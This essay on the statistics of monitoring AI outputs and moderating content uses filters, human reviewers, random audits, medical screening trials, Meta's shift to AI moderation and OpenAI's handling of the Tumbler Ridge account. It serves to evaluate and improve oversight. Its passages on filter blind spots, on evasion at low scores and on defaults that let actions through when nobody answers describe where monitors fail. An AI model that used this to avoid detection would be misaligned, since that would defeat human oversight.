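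Correlation also affects false alarms, because the harmless outputs that a filter flags often look suspicious to people too. A reviewer who rejects 2% of ordinary harmless outputs might reject 10% of the flagged ones, so an operator who measures the reviewer on randomly chosen outputs may underestimate false alarms. The million-output example avoids this problem because its reviewer's rates, 80% and 2%, apply to cases in the queue. If the reviewer rejected 10% of the harmless outputs in that queue, the pair would stop 500 harmless outputs instead of 100.

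### Counting the same evidence twice

Correlation can also mislead reviewers who know the filter's result. A reviewer who finds a flagged case suspicious may treat the flag as strong confirmation, even if the same detail triggered both the flag and the reviewer's suspicion. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of how much independent errors matter. A disease affects 0.1% of people. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and each wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them examines a patient and flags the disease, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having it. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance rises to 83.1%.

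If the doctor and the AI always made the same mistakes, the second flag would add no information and the chance of disease would still be 6.5%. Real cases probably fall between this and independence. Suppose the doctor flags 85% of the ill patients that the AI has flagged, but also 30% of the healthy ones. A patient flagged by both would then have a 17% chance of disease, and a doctor who assumed independence would overestimate that chance nearly fivefold.

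To find out when this makes AI help harmful, Amin and colleagues modelled evidence as many small clues. The person and the AI each have some of the clues, and the overlap, $\lambda$, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. In the model, the person combines the AI's estimate with their own as if there were no overlap, and so counts the shared clues twice.

When the overlap is less than one half, the AI's estimate always improves the person's judgement, however weak the AI is. When it is more than one half, a weak AI makes the person's judgement worse, because the double counting does more damage than the few new clues can repair. The AI then helps only if

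$$\tau_A > (2\lambda-1)(\tau_0+\tau_H)$$

Here $\tau$ stands for precision, which is higher when an estimate is less uncertain. The AI's evidence has precision $\tau_A$, the person's evidence has precision $\tau_H$, and what was known beforehand has precision $\tau_0$.

For example, suppose the person's evidence is as precise as the prior knowledge, and two thirds of the AI's clues overlap with the person's. Combining the person and the AI gives the best results only if the AI is between 0.67 and about 1.11 times as precise as the person. Below that range the AI does harm, and above it the AI would do better alone. If the overlap exceeds three quarters, the combination never gives the best results.

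A moderator who reads the same post as the filter probably makes many of the same errors, while a programmer who remembers what they asked the agent to do probably makes fewer of them. Amin and colleagues suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss. In monitoring, the operator could also give reviewers evidence that the filter didn't have.

The model is theoretical, and no experiment supports its exact cut-offs. A person who combined the evidence correctly would never do worse with the AI's estimate than without it, and with practice people may learn to correct for overlap. They may also give their own impressions too much weight, as in the Wikipedia experiment described earlier, and so use too little of the information the AI adds.

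### A test in breast screening

Breast screening offers a test of whether a filter can help people find more harmful cases with less work. In the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read in one of two ways. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, and the second could see the first one's assessment.

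In the other group, an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*). One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists knew the score. For scores of 8 and above, they first read the images unaided and then saw the AI's marks on suspicious areas. They were told to recall women in the riskiest 1% for further tests unless the AI was obviously wrong.

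Unlike most filters for AI outputs, this one couldn't clear a case by itself, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The AI mainly decided how much attention each one received. Lång and colleagues' interim results for about 40,000 women in the AI group show how well it concentrated the cancers:

| AI score | Women | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
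| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The 7% of women with a score of 10 had 85% of the cancers found. But the radiologists examined these mammograms more closely, so some of the difference in cancers found may come from cancers they missed in women with lower scores.

The trial measured this by following the women until their next screening, or for two years after their last, and counting interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed in that period that screening hadn't detected. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report the cancers found and the workload for the whole trial. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (2026), report the follow-up:

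| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

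Radiologists found 29% more cancers per woman screened with 44% fewer readings, and the number of false alarms barely changed. This agrees with Sorkin and Woods's argument that a system can improve when its designers plan the automated part around people's workload.

The trial can't show which part of the design was responsible. Lång and colleagues expected the scores to make radiologists more likely to recall women with high scores and less likely to recall those with low ones, and they tried to use this prevalence effect. But the marks on the images, the second reading for high scores and the instruction about the riskiest 1% could also have contributed.

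The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% also overstates the reduction in misses. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (roughly 82 against 93), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably have been found at a later screening or never have caused illness, though finding a cancer earlier can still be valuable. The trial's firmest result on misses is that they didn't become substantially more common when one radiologist instead of two read most of the scans.

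The German PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), followed 461,818 women and allows a closer look at what the AI and the radiologists each added. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently. Under the OR rule, a suspicious reading from either one sent the case to a conference, which decided jointly whether to recall the woman.

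The AI labelled 57% of mammograms "normal" before anyone read them. If a radiologist cleared a mammogram that the AI had rated highly suspicious, a safety-net alert prompted the radiologist to look again. In the group with AI support, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their minds on 1,077. This led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or 12% of the 1,679 cancers diagnosed in that group. The other radiologist might have sent some of those cases to the conference anyway.

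Radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms the AI had labelled normal and found 20 cancers, about 1% of all cancers detected. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if nobody had read these mammograms, cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI (it was 17.6% higher in the actual study), and recalls would have been 15% lower.

The AI missed at least 20 cancers. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms it labelled normal and 30 seconds on those it left unlabelled, so they may have overlooked cancers that a slower reading would have found. They also rejected 1,156 of the safety net's alerts, and Eisemann and colleagues don't yet know how many of those women had cancer. The comparison with standard reading is less reliable than MASAI's because radiologists chose when to use the AI, often after seeing its label, although Eisemann and colleagues corrected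 for this statistically.

A Spanish trial went further and left the low-risk mammograms unread. The trial applied both this procedure and standard double reading to the same 31,301 women, and the AI procedure reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%, according to France's Institut national du cancer. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that cancer detection rose by 15% and recalls by nearly 15%. Precision therefore stayed about the same, but more healthy women had to return for tests, unlike in MASAI.

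The size of the benefit depends heavily on how AI and radiologists are combined. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares MASAI's 29% increase in detection with two other prospective trials. Replacing one of two radiologists with AI raised detection by 4%, and giving a single radiologist AI support raised it by about 14%. The review gives an average for the three trials but advises against using it because they tested different things.

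The rarity of harm may be the biggest obstacle to applying these results to AI monitoring. In MASAI's interim results, about six women in every 1,000 had a cancer that screening found, and the AI gave a score of 10 to about 6.7% of the other women. If 100 outputs in a million were harmful, a filter with the same error rates would escalate about 67,000 outputs, 85 of them harmful. The reviewer would find one harmful output in about 790, whereas MASAI's radiologists found one cancer in 14.

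## Measuring what the filter lets through

The last section's calculations assumed that the filter catches 95% of harmful outputs. In live use, the operator doesn't know what share it catches. Reviewers see only the cases that the filter escalates, so their decisions can reveal false alarms but not misses.

In the main example, the filter checked a million outputs. It flagged 95 harmful ones and about 5,000 harmless ones, and missed 5 harmful ones. If it had missed 905 instead, reviewers would have seen the same cases and made the same decisions. Precision would still have been 1.9%, but the filter would have caught only 9.5% of harmful outputs instead of 95%.

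### Verification bias and selective labels

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when people who test positive are more likely to get a definitive examination than people who test negative. Suppose 100 people in a study have a disease and a new test detects 60 of them. Doctors do a biopsy on everyone who tests positive but on only one in ten of the others, which reveals 4 of the 40 missed cases. The test caught 60 of the 64 cases confirmed by biopsy, so its catch rate appears to be 94%, although the true rate is 60%.

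The doctors can correct the estimate by counting each of the 4 cases ten times, but only if they chose the one in ten at random and not because of symptoms. The MASAI breast-screening trial reduced the problem by following women after screening, since a missed cancer often becomes apparent later. In AI monitoring, by contrast, nobody may ever notice that an agent leaked a password.

Platforms' statistics can have the same gap. Facebook (2021) reported that, of the hate speech it removed, its systems had found over 97% before any user flagged it, up from 23.6% when it began publishing the figure. The company acknowledged that this rate doesn't show what its systems miss. According to Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram*, internal documents leaked by former employee Frances Haugen contained an estimate that Facebook acted on about 3% to 5%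 of hate speech. Facebook disputed such claims, but both figures can be true. If users publish 100,000 hateful posts and the platform removes 4,000, of which its systems found 3,880, the first rate is 97% and the second is 4%.

Precision, like the accuracy rate that TikTok reported, covers only content that the platform acted on. Meta, which owns Facebook, estimates precision by having people relabel a sample of that content, according to its *Precision* (2025). Two people may label an item, with a third to settle disagreements. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives an average precision of about 91% on Facebook at the end of the first half of 2026.

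In machine learning, the equivalent problem is called selective labels, and it can make a filter worse as well as hide its faults. Suppose drug sellers on a platform adopt a new code word. None of the posts labelled as harmful in the filter's training data contain the word, so the filter gives the sellers' posts low scores. No one reviews those posts, so the next round of training also includes no harmful examples of the word. If the operator also treats posts that drew no complaints as harmless, the filter learns to treat the code word as a sign that a post is harmless. Meanwhile, it gets better at detecting the kinds of harm that reviewers do see, so its measured performance improves.

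Lykouris and Weng model a review queue in which some posts go to reviewers mainly to obtain labels. They argue against permanently reserving part of the staff for this, because the number of posts and reviewers varies and a fixed reserve can waste review capacity. But outputs that an algorithm selects for labeling to improve a filter are not a random sample. Their labels can't give an unbiased miss rate unless the operator knows how likely each output was to be selected, including outputs that the filter classified as safe.

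### Random audits

An audit sample is a random selection of the outputs that the filter let through. If a share $p$ of those outputs is harmful, the chance of finding no harmful ones among $n$ is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. An audit of 3,000 outputs that finds nothing harmful shows that the rate is probably below 0.1%.

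In the million-output example, 0.1% of the 995,000 outputs that passed the filter is about 995 missed harmful outputs. The filter flagged 95 harmful outputs, so its catch rate could be as low as 9%.

The true rate among the passed outputs in that example was about 5 in a million. To establish a bound that low, reviewers would have to examine about 600,000 outputs and find none harmful. At 30 seconds each, this would take 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person. The attempt would also probably fail, because at a rate of 5 in a million, a sample of 600,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one harmful output. Finding just one raises the bound to about $4.7/n$.

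Estimating a rate requires finding more harmful cases than setting an upper bound does. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes how YouTube samples videos and gives a rule of thumb of about 100 violating videos for an error of no more than 20%. The random error in a count of rare cases is roughly its square root, so a count of 100 has a standard error of 10 and a 95% interval of about plus or minus 20. At a rate of 5 in a million, finding 100 harmful outputs would take 20 million reviews. Liu reports that simple random samples often contained none of YouTube's rarer violations.

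Auditors also make mistakes, and harmful cases are even rarer in an audit than in the review queue. If auditors miss 30% of harmful cases, as people did in Wolfe's search task when 1% of cases contained a target, the bound rises from $3/n$ to about $4.3/n$. Leaving out unfinished reviews can also make the rate look too low because, as Liu points out, violating videos may take longer to verify.

False alarms by the auditors can matter more than their misses. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system used at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, and give a standard correction:

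$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{measured rate} - f}{s - f}$$

Here $s$ and $f$ are the labeller's catch rate and false alarm rate. Suppose 0.1% of items are harmful, $s$ is 90% and $f$ is 0.1%. The measured rate is then 0.19%, nearly twice the true one. The formula recovers 0.1%, but only if the operator knows $f$ precisely. An operator who believed $f$ was 0.15% would calculate 0.04%. Pinterest prefers to publish the uncorrected figure and track the labeller's error rates separately.

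Pinterest's labeller is an AI model, which made labelling more than ten times cheaper than human review and about 15 times faster. Before using the model for a given policy, Pinterest tests it on items that experts have labelled, and people then check a random sample of its daily labels. The lower cost makes large audits affordable, but the labels still contain the errors that the formula corrects for.

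### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Harmful outputs that the filter let through are probably more common just below its threshold than among outputs with very low scores. An operator can therefore review more of the high-scoring ones, then weight each case by the inverse of its chance of selection. Suppose a million outputs passed the filter and reviewers can examine 2,000:

| Filter's score | Outputs passed | Reviewed | Chance of selection | Harmful found | Estimated harmful |
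|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 4 | 4 × 10 = 40 |
| Lower | 990,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 990 | 1 | 1 × 990 = 990 |

The weighted estimate is 1,030 harmful outputs, or about 0.1%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 0.25% (5 harmful cases in 2,000), which is too high because the sample heavily overrepresents high-scoring outputs.

Almost all of the estimate comes from a single low-scoring case. If the sample had missed it, the estimate would have been 40, even though, by the rule of three, up to 2,970 harmful outputs could still have been among the 990,000. Weighted sampling makes an estimate more precise if the filter's scores predict harm well, but it can't rule out a large blind spot at low scores unless reviewers check many low-scoring outputs.

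Liu shows that the random error is smallest when the chance of selection is proportional to the square root of the expected rate of harm. If outputs in one group are 100 times as likely to be harmful as those in another, reviewers should sample the first group ten times as densely. Each harmful case from the first group then counts a tenth as much in the estimate as one from the second.

An operator who estimates those rates from past samples can repeat the error of selective labels. If earlier samples contained no harmful videos in some range of scores, the estimated rate there is zero, and the formula assigns no further reviews to that range. Meanwhile, people who want to evade the filter may produce more videos with those scores. Liu's remedy is to draw 10% to 50% of the sample without regard to score. If that share is 10%, no case can have more than ten times the weight it would have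 in an ordinary random sample.

Pinterest selects items according to their view counts and the risk scores from its safety models. Dobi and colleagues found that including the risk score raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 in three policy areas. The estimate's precision improves by less than that, because a few heavily weighted items can dominate the result. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can usually detect a relative change of 5% to 6.5% in the violation rate from one week to the next, so a rise from 0.100% to 0.107% would be large enough to detect.

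### A second source of reports

An operator can also compare the filter's findings with reports from people who noticed harm on their own. Let $F$ be the number of harmful outputs that the filter found, $R$ the number that people reported and $O$ the overlap, meaning those that both found. If the two sources are independent, the filter catches the same share of reported cases as of all cases, so the estimated total is

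$$N = \frac{F\,R}{O}$$

Suppose the filter found 80 harmful sessions and employees reported 20, including 16 that the filter had also found. The filter caught 80% of the reported sessions, so the estimated total is 100. Of the estimated 20 that the filter missed, employees reported 4 and nobody found the other 16.

Estimating the filter's catch rate from the share of employee-reported sessions it also flagged fails when both sources find the same easy cases. Suppose 1,000 sessions are harmful, 100 conspicuously and 900 subtly. The filter catches all of the conspicuous ones and 90 of the subtle ones, or 19% of the total. Employees report 20 sessions, all conspicuous. The filter flagged all 20, so its estimated catch rate is 100%, and the estimated number of harmful sessions is only 190.

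OpenAI's internal monitor may therefore miss more than its perfect agreement with employees' reports suggests. Even if those reports were a random sample of harmful sessions, catching 20 out of 20 would still be compatible with a miss rate of about 14%.

On social media, the formula can instead greatly overestimate the total, because users can't report a post that the filter removes before anyone sees it, and there may be almost no overlap between reports and the filter's flags. To avoid this, the operator would have to have the filter flag posts without removing them, then compare those flags with the reports.

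User reports also miss some violating content because the people who saw it were looking for it, as Dobi and colleagues note. For example, a person who persuades a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon has no reason to complain about the answer. At Pinterest, the estimated rate of violating content correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. A fall in complaints is therefore poor evidence that a filter has improved.

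### Sending known cases through the filter

The quickest way to find misses is to test the filter on outputs known to be harmful. Such a test needs far fewer cases than a random audit because every case is harmful. If the filter catches all of 300 test cases, the rule of three puts its miss rate on cases of that kind below about 1%.

 

A random audit that includes few harmful cases can't test a filter nearly as well as a test set that includes many. In Jarmak's example, a sample of 100 items from a coding agent's work contains only two defects, so missing one changes the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points. In a test set with 40 defects, each miss changes it by 2.5 points.

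The weakness of such tests is that they cover only the kinds of harm that someone thought to include. Suppose a filter catches 95% of the kinds in the test, but a fifth of real harm is of other kinds, of which it catches 10%. Its true catch rate is then

$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.78$$

and adding more test cases of the familiar kinds would only make the 95% more precise. Known cases added to the review queue to keep reviewers alert bypass the filter, so they measure the reviewer's misses and not the filter's. Random audits can find unfamiliar kinds of harm, and the operator can then add those to the test set.

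### How platforms measure what remains

Large platforms publish an estimate, usually called prevalence, of how much violating content people still see. YouTube's version is the violative view rate. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube samples views, sends the videos to reviewers and calculates the share that broke its rules, excluding spam. The rate fell from 0.63% to 0.72% in the last quarter of 2017 to between 0.08% and 0.09% in the last quarter of 2024. Arnold Barnett, a statistician Google hired to assess the method, called it "thoroughly sensible" in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (2021).

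Meta also samples views (*Corrections and adjustments*, 2024), so a post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one view (Facebook, 2019). In the second quarter of 2026, violent and graphic content accounted for 0.20% to 0.21% of views on Facebook, and nudity and sexual activity for 0.07% to 0.08%.

Prevalence covers the whole system. It includes posts the filter never detected, posts people saw while a review was pending and posts a reviewer wrongly left up. It can also change when the filter doesn't. When the prevalence of violent content rose from 0.15%–0.16% over two quarters, Meta attributed the rise to world events.

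A low prevalence doesn't imply a low miss rate. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) relate the two through the catch rate, which is the number of violating posts removed divided by the total number of violating posts. If 2,000 violating posts remain among a million, a platform that removed 8,000 caught 80%, while one that removed 500 caught 20%. The calculation needs a count of posts, so it can't directly use prevalence measured in views. Wei and colleagues found in simulations that estimating the catch rate takes much less work when posts are sampled by classifier score.

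Changes in labelling can look like changes in content. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06%–0.07% to 0.09%–0.11% at the end of 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to better training and new procedures for reviewers, which changed how they labelled the samples. The published ranges are too narrow to cover a labelling shift of this size.

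The same report announced that Meta would start using AI tools to measure prevalence. In the next report, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook had fallen from 0.10%–0.11% to 0.07%–0.08%, and Meta credited AI models that had closed gaps in enforcement. Some of the fall could also come from the new way of measuring. If the models that label the sample miss the same posts as the models that remove content, those posts will stay on the platform and won't be counted in the prevalence figure.

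Companies that monitor AI agents would need a different unit, because most commands have no audience. They could weight each command by the damage it could do. A command with access to a live customer database would then be far more likely to enter the audit than one that edits a test file. The companies could use the audit to estimate how much of the potential damage got past the filter, but the estimate would depend on correctly judging which commands were dangerous.

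## Who has the final say: defaults, appeals and legal duties

A reviewer's judgement matters only if the reviewer has the authority to decide and uses it in time. Two companies with the same filter and equally skilled reviewers can therefore make very different mistakes, depending on what happens to an output before a person looks at it and what happens if nobody ever does.

### Four ways to divide authority

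| Arrangement | What happens without a person's decision | Error it favours |
|---|---|---|
| The filter blocks and people hear appeals | The output stays blocked | False alarms |
| The output waits for approval | The output stays on hold | False alarms and delay |
| The filter ranks cases and people decide | Cases low on the list go through | Misses |
| The output goes ahead and people review it later | The output stands | Misses |

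Appeals bring in someone who knows the case and has a reason to explain it, such as the person who wrote the post. But few people may use them. Suppose a filter wrongly removes 1,000 posts, posters appeal a tenth of the removals, and reviewers restore 80% of the posts they reconsider. Then 80 posts return and 920 stay down. Doubling the number of appeals would restore another 80 posts, while perfect reviewers would restore only 20 more.

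Whether approval in advance is the strictest arrangement depends on the approvers. If they accept nearly everything, as most users of coding agents do, the system misses about as many problems as one that lets actions go ahead without approval, and it is slower.

A filter that only ranks cases has no formal authority to decide them, but it can still determine the outcome of most. If it flags 5,000 outputs and reviewers have time for 500, the ranking determines which 4,500 nobody reads. OpenAI's internal monitor avoided this problem in March 2026 by escalating few enough cases for people to read them all, but this meant relying on the filter's classification of everything else.

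### When nobody answers

In Claude Code, a request to delete the user's home directory lapses into a refusal after two minutes. Other systems treat silence as consent. Let $u$ be the share of cases in which nobody answers, and $s$ the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops when there is an answer. The share of harmful actions stopped is then

$$u+(1-u)s \;\text{ if silence means no,}\qquad (1-u)s \;\text{ if silence means yes.}$$

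The same formulas give the share of harmless actions stopped, with the reviewer's false rejection rate in place of $s$. Suppose nobody answers half the time, and take the careful and inattentive reviewers from the earlier calculation of the review band:

| Reviewer | Silence means | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | No | 90% | 51% |
| Careful | Yes | 40% | 1% |
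| Inattentive | No | 57% | 51% |
| Inattentive | Yes | 7% | 1% |

Changing the default moves every figure by 50 percentage points, the share of cases that go unanswered. Replacing the inattentive reviewer with the careful one raises the share of harm stopped by only 33 points. To know how safe a system is, an operator should therefore measure both how often reviewers answer and how well they judge.

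Refusal is a sensible default when a wrong refusal does little harm. It is harder to justify for an urgent repair at night, when silence may just mean that the engineer is asleep. Auto mode has the same weakness because it returns control to the user after repeated blocks, and an unattended run may have no user present.

Defaults also settle disagreements. After a serious alert from its internal cascade, OpenAI expects its teams to pause the activity unless they can show that the alert is false, so a team that can't agree should pause. If the rule instead required proof of danger before a pause, a team that couldn't agree would let the activity continue.

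### How authority affects effort

Reviewers may also work less hard when their decisions count for less. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an organisation that must give a decision either to a person or to an AI. The AI's choices fit the organisation's aims better. The person must make an effort to find out more about the options, and has less reason to do so if the AI will probably decide anyway.

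A simplified version of the argument shows the mechanism. Let $e$ be the chance that a reviewer comes to understand a case, and suppose the effort this takes costs the reviewer $e^2/2$. Let $b$ be the value the reviewer places on getting the case right, and $q$ the chance that the reviewer's finding determines the outcome. The reviewer then chooses $e$ to maximise

$$q\,b\,e - \tfrac{1}{2}e^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e = q\,b$$

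If $b$ is 0.8 and the reviewer always decides, the reviewer understands 80% of cases. If the filter's verdict stands in three out of four cases regardless of what the reviewer finds, the reviewer understands only 20%. An organisation that keeps reviewers as a formality may therefore find that they add little and conclude that it never needed them.

Athey, Bryan and Gans found that an organisation is more likely to give a person authority when it needs that person's effort. Such an organisation may also choose to invest less in the AI's reliability, or adopt an AI that may be biased, because a person who can rely on an excellent AI has little reason to investigate. In monitoring, this would mean accepting a worse filter to keep reviewers alert, which is worthwhile only if their extra effort catches more harm than the better filter would have caught.

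The record of Anthropic's paid testers is a reason for caution about that trade. They had full authority over each command but stopped few of the dangerous ones, perhaps because they had nothing of their own to lose. In the formula, $q$ was 1 and $b$ was small.

### Meta's shift from reviewers to AI

Meta has been moving authority from reviewers to AI on a large scale. In a March announcement, *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) said it would rely less on outside firms and deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years, once they consistently outperformed its existing methods. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the firms whose staff had reviewed posts by hand. Meta said people would still play "a key role" in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against account bans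 and reports to the police.

The new systems use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times, these models already handled about half the requests that used to go to human reviewers. Meta planned to raise this to over 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year. The Financial Times expected the change to save billions of dollars a year, but Meta disputes that cost was the motive and points to quality.

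Meta's early tests covered individual tasks. One system found twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Others found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Meta chose which results to publish. Scams are also well suited to automated detection because their signs may be spread across many accounts or logins that a reviewer wouldn't see together.

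By July, a Meta spokesman was making a broader claim, that the new tools made 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and caught 10% more violations. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) recounts the claim from a New York Times report. Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, of which 900 break the rules and 100 don't. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, the AI would remove 990 violating posts and 87 harmless ones. That would be a real advance, since moving a threshold alone couldn't produce both improvements.

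In its statement, Meta doesn't explain how large the test was, which languages it covered or who decided the right answers. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that the models were trained partly on reviewers' past decisions on appeals. If Meta also used decisions like those to score the test, this could have given the models a large advantage over ordinary reviewers, who may not have been trained on them.

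Meta employees gave a quite different account in interviews that the Guardian published in November 2026, summarised in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026). They described "skeleton teams", some with about half their former staff, and AI systems that misjudge nuance, particularly in languages other than English. One had tried to raise a problem with certain teams and found that they no longer existed. Another said that getting help with a difficult case was hard even for users who knew someone at the company.

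Meta's figures and the employees' accounts could both be accurate. Suppose reviewers used to make 90 mistakes in English for every 10 in other languages. If AI cuts the English mistakes to 72 but raises the others to 15, the total falls by 13%, from 100 to 87. Speakers of the other languages would still see 50% more mistakes.

An organisation can make fewer mistakes in its first decisions and still leave more users with a wrong decision if its appeals process is weaker. If appeals to human reviewers correct half of 100 mistakes, 50 remain. If the AI makes 87 mistakes but a weaker appeals process corrects only a fifth of them, about 70 remain. A test of first decisions alone wouldn't detect this.

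Employees are well placed to know how many colleagues they have left and whether anyone answers a query. They are less able to estimate an error rate because they mostly see cases that went wrong. The people who spoke to the Guardian may also be unusually critical, and some may fear for their jobs.

One outside count gives the employees' view some support. bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that the group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. That is about six times as many per month. But the count covers only takedowns the group heard about, and more people may have learned to report them. The totals also don't separate wrongful takedowns from justified ones, or takedowns by AI from those by people.

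The best-documented complaints concern individual bans. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business through accounts with nearly a million followers. In March she learned that Meta had flagged the accounts for deletion under its fraud rules. She appealed, but a week later Meta turned her down and told her she could not request another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs a group that celebrates Juneteenth, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal agency and messaged Meta staff, but got the accounts back only when the Times intervened.

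Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the Times asked about. If so, the cases aren't evidence against the new AI, but the appeals process still failed to correct mistakes that Meta could recognise when the Times asked about them. Neither these five cases nor the more than 60,000 signatures on a petition for human review of appeals can show how often this happens.

It is also unclear how much of the appeals process people still run. Constantin writes that Meta gave AI more power over both bans and appeals, while Meta's announcement promised that people would play a key role in appeals against bans. Both would be true if AI handled most appeals and people handled a few. To settle the dispute, Meta would have to let outsiders re-examine a random sample of its decisions, broken down by language, and count the errors that remained after appeals.

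### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, people made the final decision about a ChatGPT account that OpenAI's automated system had flagged. The account belonged to Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in British Columbia. OpenAI's vice president of global policy explains in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026) that human reviewers considered whether the account broke OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

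The authorities say that on 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home and five students and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured.

The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) describes what happened between the flag and the ban. Over several days, Van Rootselaar had written about scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged OpenAI's leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised to the town. Fortune's report on the apology (2026) attributes the decision to the dozen employees rather than to the leaders.

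Who had the final say is now disputed in court. Lawsuits by people who were at the school allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended a referral, but that the public relations and policy department overruled them. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that the head of that department took part. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him. In his quoted statement, he doesn't address whether the investigators recommended a referral.

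British Columbia has also sued, and its complaint repeats the allegation that OpenAI's management rejected its reviewers' advice. No court has tested these claims, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026). OpenAI has asked for the dismissal of dozens of the related suits, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia. *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the company is also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents. OpenAI's own statements and the Journal's reporting establish only that the account was correctly flagged, that a human review followed, that staff disagreed, and that OpenAI banned the account but did not call the police.

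The filter therefore worked, and a more sensitive one wouldn't have changed the outcome. That depended on a second threshold, the standard for telling the police. The Journal quotes OpenAI's reasons for setting that standard high, including users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause.

The method used earlier for the review band can show what such a standard implies. Let $p$ be the chance that a user will attack someone, $W$ the cost of an unnecessary referral, $M$ the cost of an attack and $s$ the chance that the police would prevent it. A referral is worthwhile when

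$$p\,s\,M > (1-p)\,W \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{W}{W+sM}$$

If an attack is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary referral and the police would always prevent it, the company should refer anyone with more than about a 0.1% chance of attacking. If the police would prevent one attack in ten, the threshold rises to about 1%. Both thresholds are far below what most people would call "credible and imminent". But about 99 of every 100 people just above a 1% threshold would never have attacked anyone. A company that gives heavy weight to those people's privacy and safety would set $W$, the harm of an unnecessary referral, much higher, and the threshold would rise with it.

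The value of $s$ in this case is uncertain. British Columbia argues in its lawsuit that one phone call could have prevented the attack. But police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. A report from OpenAI might have given them the information they lacked, or it might only have led to another visit.

The ban did not stop Van Rootselaar from using ChatGPT either, because she opened a second account. OpenAI had a system meant to catch banned users who return, but the company discovered the account only after police released her name. If a company bans a user without referring them to police, it can lose track of the person, and the police may never learn of them.

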